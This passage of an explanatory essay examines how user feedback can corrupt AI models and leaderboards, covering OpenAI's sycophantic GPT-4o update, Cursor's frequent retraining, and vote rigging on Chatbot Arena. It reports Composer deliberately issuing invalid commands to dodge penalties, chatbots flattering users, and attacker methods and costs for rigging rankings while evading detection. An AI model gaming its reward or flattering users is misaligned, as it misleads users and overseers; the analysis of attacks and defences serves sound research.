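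A limit of four ratings per account on any one subject would stop a single account from supplying 200 ratings, but not a Sybil attack in which 50 accounts supply four each. A filter that looked for similar messages across accounts would have a better chance of catching the attack, since honest users are unlikely to send 200 messages about an animal that doesn't exist.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn more than tone or politeness from ratings, but it doesn't show that one user could make ChatGPT tell everyone about wags.

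### The flattering update of April 2025

Honest users can also push a model in a bad direction. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025).

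On Sunday night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called that account "relatively thin" but praised the longer one that followed on May 2. In it, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures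 for how much each change had contributed.

A new reward signal can weaken an old one. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the company adds the second score to the first at a weight of 0.2, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.04, although neither reward model has changed.

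Han and colleagues measured a similar trade-off at Meta. In live tests, a chatbot trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than one trained without that signal, and a larger weight raised the gain to 28%. The replies also became more "positive and bubbly", while helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight, the chatbot repeatedly ended replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model earns a higher score without improving at what the score was meant to measure.

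### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares their reactions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will tend to do well in such a test.

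Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the chosen version won the A/B test because people returned to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it. OpenAI's account mentions usage patterns only as one of several measures.

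The problem probably began before the April training change. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the same investigation, Altman and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March. The writers described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said that it understood them as no person ever had.

OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block its release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. The company said in its first account that it would change how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say that it would stop training on ratings.

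The filters that Meta's researchers developed after BlenderBot 3 would have been little help here because, like Dawid-Skene, they rely on most ratings being right, and the problem was in the ratings as a whole. A control item might have worked better. If OpenAI had given some users a flattering answer that it knew to be wrong, their ratings would have shown how often people reward flattery over accuracy.

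### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, releases retrained models much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model learns from which suggestions people accept as they work. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

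Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore encourages the model to make suggestions that users will accept more than 25% of the time. But in this example, one fake acceptance cancels three honest rejections, so if 30 honest programmers rejected a bad suggestion, 11 fake acceptances would give it a positive average reward. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, so the number would differ.

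In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. This is still batch retraining, but each batch covers hours instead of months. In an A/B test, programmers kept slightly more of the retrained model's edits and sent 3% fewer dissatisfied messages.

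Frequent retraining also gave the model new ways to earn rewards without doing the work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty on tasks it would probably fail by issuing an invalid command, and according to the company, it began doing so on purpose. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The company noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

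Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people with work to finish complain when a model performs badly. This is true of honest users, but a saboteur would reward the bad behaviour.

The five questions about a system's exposure give mixed answers for Cursor:

- **Who may contribute?** People who use the editor do so automatically, and neither of Cursor's posts mentions a check on who they are.
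- **How much can one user count?** The posts mention no limit. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so 50 accounts making 1,000 requests each would supply only 0.15%. That is negligible for common code but could be most of the activity for a rarely used software library.
- **How long is the delay?** It lasts only hours. An attacker could learn the same day whether a method had worked, though the company could also repair the damage the same day.
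- **Who sees the result?** Other users receive the same model. A software company could profit if it suggested that company's library, and a criminal could profit if it wrote insecure code.
- **What does the operator test?** Composer has to pass several sets of tests before release. Jain does not describe an equivalent step for Tab. Such tests may contain no questions about an obscure library.

Like the MIT attack, fake acceptances can reinforce only what the current model already suggests, so an attacker can't simply use them to dictate new code.

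### Shared training and personal memory

A chatbot can adapt to one user without changing for everyone else. With a memory feature, the service stores notes about a user and adds them to the model's input in that user's later conversations. Custom instructions, which users write themselves, work similarly. Neither changes the model's parameters. If an attacker fills his account's memory with false statements about wags, other users who ask about them will still get the ordinary answer, unless the company later trains on the attacker's conversations.

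Much feedback belongs in such a personal store anyway. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected critical remarks that people had made to chatbots in real conversations. It used a language model to separate complaints that should affect answers to everyone from personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The model put only 47.9% in the first group. A human reviewer checked 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86%.

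Sorting feedback this way would keep one person's diet from changing the recipes everyone else gets, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. A false claim about an animal or a stock index looks like a correction that should apply to everyone, so the program would probably send it to shared training.

If a correction is saved only in one user's personal memory, the model will repeat the error to other users. Memory can also make the model's flattery of that user worse. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

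Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A habit planted in one version might then stay within that organisation, and outsiders would find it harder to influence that version. But each version would learn from far fewer people, so a handful of employees could have much more influence over it than over a shared model.

### What developers disclose about filtering

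Developers have said more about how they turn feedback into rewards than about how they check who supplied it. In Meta's paper, which is the clearest on this, Han and colleagues write that they did no major filtering of the data for their reward model and kept adversarial examples. They had tried to remove ratings that punished the chatbot for properly refusing a dangerous request, but this barely reduced the bias. They relied instead on the separate safety reward to counteract it. That could help against users who reward dangerous answers, but a safety model would be unlikely to penalize a false statement about a harmless animal.

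OpenAI's two explanations of the GPT-4o update describe its reward signals and tests in detail, but they don't mention whether the company filters ratings for manipulation, limits how many each account can contribute, or gives some users' ratings more weight. Cursor's posts don't mention these safeguards either. Both companies may have them and keep them secret, as Digg did with its ranking formula, in which case outsiders can't tell how well the systems are protected.

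Companies could disclose more without helping attackers much. They could publish the share of ratings they discard, whether they cap each user's contribution, and the results of tests in which their own staff try to plant a false fact. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a cap exists if the company kept the size of the cap secret.

The lack of information also affects users who want to influence a model openly. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and examined the feedback features in its interface. They found that the features encouraged quick, individual comments on performance and discouraged discussion or contributions from groups. A patients' association that wants to correct medical answers can't submit a joint statement through the thumbs-down button. Its members could all click the button separately, but the company might see this as coordinated manipulation.

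### What users notice and other models miss

A company could avoid manipulated ratings by ignoring users altogether and having another language model judge the replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested what it would lose. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a language model insert one of four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect. This gave them 2,000 faulty answers with known solutions. They then asked two models to improve each answer, with and without simulated feedback from a user who explained the problem. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations:

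| Model and type of answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The feedback helped both models, but a stronger model used as a judge often did not detect the improvement. In real conversations where only the answer revised with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose that answer 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It tended to favour changes in style over corrections of substance. Earlier studies had used such judges to conclude that user feedback was too noisy to be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this conclusion came from the judges' errors.

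The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors, because the real conversations had no known solution to check against. A language model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed with a human only slightly more often than chance would predict. The study tested revisions of single answers and did not retrain any model.

A thumbs-down is less useful than an explanation. When the simulated user said only that something was wrong, the share of inserted errors that Gemini fixed rose by about three percentage points, compared with nine when the user gave a full explanation. For Qwen, the gains were 10 and 32 points. A company might therefore learn more from users' comments than from more clicks, although comments also make it easier for an attacker to present a falsehood convincingly.

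These results are a problem for any filter that uses a language model to decide which feedback to trust. The most valuable corrections come from people who know something the model doesn't, such as a programmer who has just run the code and seen it fail. A filter that rejects feedback the model disagrees with would lose many of these corrections, but one that accepts feedback the model can't verify would also accept false feedback from pranksters. An operator needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell real corrections from false ones, which could come from running the code, checking a reliable source, or asking unconnected users.

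## Voting on chatbots: public leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two chatbot replies and choose the better one. Developers can train models on such choices, but the site uses them to rank models on a public leaderboard. The site opened in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. In January 2025, two research teams estimated that a few hundred to a few thousand false votes could move a model up the leaderboard. Later that year, a third team complained that large developers could improve their positions without false votes by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best.

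### From votes to scores

A visitor types a question, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models without naming them. The names appear only after the visitor picks one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the visitor cast them while the names were hidden, and people may vote as often as they like.

Models meet different opponents, so a simple count of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak ones. Arena instead gives each chatbot a score with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use for pairs of replies but on a different scale:

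chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the formula gives it a 64% chance of winning. A computer fits all the scores to the recorded votes at once. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the site at first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo applies the same formula to one battle at a time and raises the winner's score by more if the win was unexpected.

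Suppose two models have each fought 5,000 battles, without ties, against opponents of average strength. The leader won 2,630 and the challenger 2,600. Against such opponents, a model's score is 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses) points above the average, which gives the leader 18.1 and the challenger 13.9. The challenger needs 64 extra wins against other models to overtake the leader. If the extra wins come against the leader itself, 31 are enough, because each one also counts as a loss for the leader. With the same percentages of wins but different numbers of votes, the figures are:

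| Battles per model | Extra wins needed against other models | Extra wins needed against the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 64 | 31 |
| 50,000 | 633 | 301 |

A newly listed model may have only 1,000 votes, so it is comparable to an item that few people have used. But an attacker can't choose which two models a battle compares. With 129 models and random selection, any particular pair appears about once in 8,000 battles.

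Honest votes can also leave first place almost undecided. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, a study by researchers at MIT and IBM, looked for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. In one set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to replace the top model with another version of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the top model had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. The result means that a narrow lead is weak evidence of which model is better. It doesn't mean that an attacker could take first place by adding two votes, because the researchers picked those two in hindsight from the whole set. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores.

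### Why hiding the names was not enough

Voters aren't told which model wrote which answer, which should stop them from voting for a favourite, but models can be recognised by their wording. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team from Google and several universities, collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to distinguish one model's answers from the rest by the words they contained. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most models.

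Asking a model its name also worked, but Chatbot Arena already discarded votes in which an answer revealed a name. Writing style is much harder to filter out. Min and colleagues tested their own classifier on answers from the live site, using three models and sets of 30 questions. It correctly identified between 22 and 30 answers in each set. *InterPol* (2026) also found that anonymous models remained identifiable.

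A developer would recognise its own model even more easily than these outsiders did, and it has the most to gain from a higher rank. The site could make recognition harder by choosing the questions itself, but the main reason to trust the votes as a guide to ordinary use is that people can ask whatever they like.

### Two estimates of the votes needed

Both teams added false votes to about 1.7 million real ones on their own computers and recalculated the ranking. Neither cast false votes on the live site. Huang and colleagues reported votes separately from "interactions", meaning all the battles an attacker had to request, while Min and colleagues called every such battle a vote.

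| | Huang and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Battles the attacker tries to influence | Those that seem to include the promoted model | All of them |
| Example | From second place to first | Up about ten places on average |
| Battles requested | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| Votes cast for or against the promoted model | 696 | Only a small part of the total |

The 696 votes required 45,000 battles because a particular model appears in only about one battle in 65. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 battles. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked model in the test climbed four places with 381 votes.

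Min and colleagues wrote that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank, but their main test used 20,000 votes to gain ten places, or 2,000 votes per place. The comparison with Huang and colleagues is also uneven because Min's team mostly promoted models well below the top. Min's own simulation offers a fairer comparison. Voting only on the promoted model's battles gained about four places with the same 20,000 votes, so using every battle was about two and a half times as effective.

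Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. The attacker sometimes misidentified models, and other people kept voting. An attacker who knew only the public scores gained three places on average, while one who also had the past votes gained five.

### How a vote on two other models helps

A model can rise in a Bradley-Terry ranking without receiving any new votes, most obviously when the model just above it loses to another model. Its score can also rise when a past opponent's score does. Suppose model T has won 60% of its battles against X, which suggests that T belongs about 70 points above X. If false votes for X over Y then raise X's score, the calculation raises T's score as well, because T's past wins now count as wins over a stronger model.

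Min and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the promoted model never appeared in the new battles. Votes on battles between other models still raised it five or six places. Voting only for the promoted model gained nothing, because the attacker never had the chance.

This makes the fraud harder to find, because the accounts might never vote on the model they are promoting. An operator looking for accounts that always favour one company's model could miss them. It also weakens a possible defence, which is to show a model less often when someone seems to be promoting it.

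### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack as

(accounts × price of an account) + (actions × price of an action) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, an attacker would need only one account, and the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. But Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users before the study. The researchers reported the weakness in August 2024 and worked with the operators, who were adding login and reCAPTCHA by the time the paper appeared.

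Requiring logins and limiting battles per account force an attacker to use more accounts. If each account could take part in 100 battles, the 45,000 battles needed to reach first place would require 450 accounts. At $0.26 each, the American price for a text-message verification, verifying these accounts would cost $117 if the site blocked none of them. A limit of ten battles per account would raise the cost to $1,170 but would also restrict enthusiastic honest users.

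Refusing repeated questions could raise an attacker's costs, because a classifier trained on one question may not work on another. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing a new question costs about $2.20. At that price, the 696 votes would cost about $1,500 if the rule applied only to votes that count, or $99,000 if it applied to every battle. That would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a company that spends far more on advertising a new model. Min and colleagues found that their classifier still worked on questions it had not seen in training, so the rule may cost some attackers much less.

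Min and colleagues tested three ways of recognising false votes:

| Defence | Effect in the simulation | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep giving the same response | Removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Attackers who varied their responses |
| Compare each user's votes with normal voting | Caught several kinds of attack | Attackers who cast about 20% of their votes normally: detection fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain |
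| Discard votes against a strong favourite | Cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven | The remaining six or seven places |

Discarding surprising votes also distorts a ranking based on honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the strictest filter in the test would delete the 25% of votes that went the other way, and the better model would appear to win every time. It would also be hard to show that a new version of an old model had improved.

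An attacker can also hide by voting in line with the public ranking in battles that don't matter to him. Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly false scores, so that an account whose votes followed them too closely could be detected. Like Reddit's vote fuzzing, this would also mislead honest readers. Adding more noise would catch more attackers but distort the ranking more. They concluded that no defence could stop a rich attacker who hired enough people to cast votes that looked normal.

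TTS Arena, a similar leaderboard for synthetic voices, has rules (*Voting*) that limit what an attacker can choose. Visitors may type their own text, but a vote affects the ranking only if the text is a line that the site picked at random and had not used before. reCAPTCHA's random assignment of words similarly kept 4chan from concentrating on a few of them. The site also requires an account at least 30 days old and looks for groups of accounts that share an internet address and favour the same model. If it finds one, it removes the votes and recalculates the scores without telling the voters. But a leaderboard that ignores people's own questions measures less of what they use a model for.

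### Has anyone rigged a chatbot leaderboard?

When Huang and colleagues published their paper, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since the simulations suggest that a careful attacker would look like an ordinary voter.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on September 17, 2025, the company added a filter to remove votes from users with statistically unusual patterns. The company said these users were voting arbitrarily, which could mean either carelessness or fraud. In January 2026 it began applying its filters for revealed model names and poor-quality data more consistently, and reported only minimal changes in the rankings. The log doesn't attribute either change to a known case of organised rigging.

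People have tried to manipulate at least one similar leaderboard. 3D Arena asks visitors to compare three-dimensional models made by AI. After its operator began requiring a login, he reported in a forum post that some users were "trying to skew votes against certain models" (dylanebert, in *Preventing cheating*). He removed some users from the count. *3D Arena* (2025) later described a statistical test that compares each person's votes with the community's and had flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. An honest voter would rarely cross the test's strict threshold by chance, but the test might flag someone with sincerely unusual taste and miss an attacker who casts only a few votes per account.

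### Choosing which model to submit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large developers. Developers could test unreleased models on the site under code names, see the results in private and withdraw the weaker versions, all without fake votes. According to the study, one company tested 27 private variants before releasing a model. The researchers analysed more than 2 million comparisons, The Decoder reported. Some of them worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

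Testing many variants can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good models with 1,000 votes each. Random variation in the votes gives each score a typical error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 22 points too high. A filter for suspicious accounts would not detect this, because every voter was honest.

The remedy is to collect new votes after the developer has chosen a variant. If the winner receives 9,000 more, the 22 points shrink to about two. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this argument. It calculates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The rough method used here gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. The response dismisses an estimate of over 100 points because it came from a simulation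 with an arbitrarily chosen amount of variation.

LMArena also denied that the policy was secret or reserved for large companies. It had published the policy in March 2024, any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine in the first months of 2025. LMArena considered helping companies find their best model a benefit. It also disputed the figure of a 112% performance gain from training on the site's data, replying that this came from a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model and didn't show what would happen on the leaderboard.

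LMArena has the better argument about luck, provided that fresh votes arrive. But its reply doesn't settle whether the variant that voters like best is the best model. Weeks earlier, Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the public version gave shorter answers and lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the one people had voted for. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles. Willison (2025) quoted its statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". More votes would not have corrected the ranking, because people did prefer the experimental version, which was a different model from the one they could download.

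### Arena's rules in 2026

After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In September 2025 it introduced a broader rule under which any model tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" label after its release. The rule requires "enough fresh votes" but doesn't specify a number.

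Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw them. Developers can't stop the test of a model that is already public. A company that wants a model's score shown before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the list if the two differ. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 case. The central complaint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* remains, since the public still doesn't see the scores of variants that a developer drops. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these private tests to improve their models, which benefits those that test most often.

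The policy doesn't mention fake votes. It says anybody can audit the leaderboard, because Arena has published its ranking program and some of its data. An outside auditor can use these to check the calculations, but can't look for coordinated accounts among votes that Arena hasn't released.

Independent tests have therefore relied on older or smaller collections. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) used about 1.8 million public votes from 2024 to calculate how much fraud a claim about two models could withstand. If one model leads another by 100 votes in their direct battles, the lead survives 99 forged votes but only 49 flipped ones, because flipping a vote takes it from one model and gives it to the other. The paper's actual guarantees are slightly lower, by 10% and 12% for one pair. A leaderboard could print such a number next to each claim to show readers how much they were trusting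 the filters. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found rankings vulnerable to three kinds of manipulation that require few resources, but it did not test them on a live site for ethical reasons, and it expected large leaderboards to require more false votes. Only Arena is therefore in a position to know how well its present defences work.

Arena has become a large business, and some of its customers have models on its leaderboard. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported in October that investors had valued Arena at $3.1 billion, and that it has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. Arena therefore has reason to protect its reputation for fairness, but also to keep large developers happy.

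The company also ranks models by signals other than votes. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, has been based partly on whether users download the agent's files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals may be more reliable than quick votes, because people who need a file have little reason to pretend. Someone promoting an agent could still download files they don't need.
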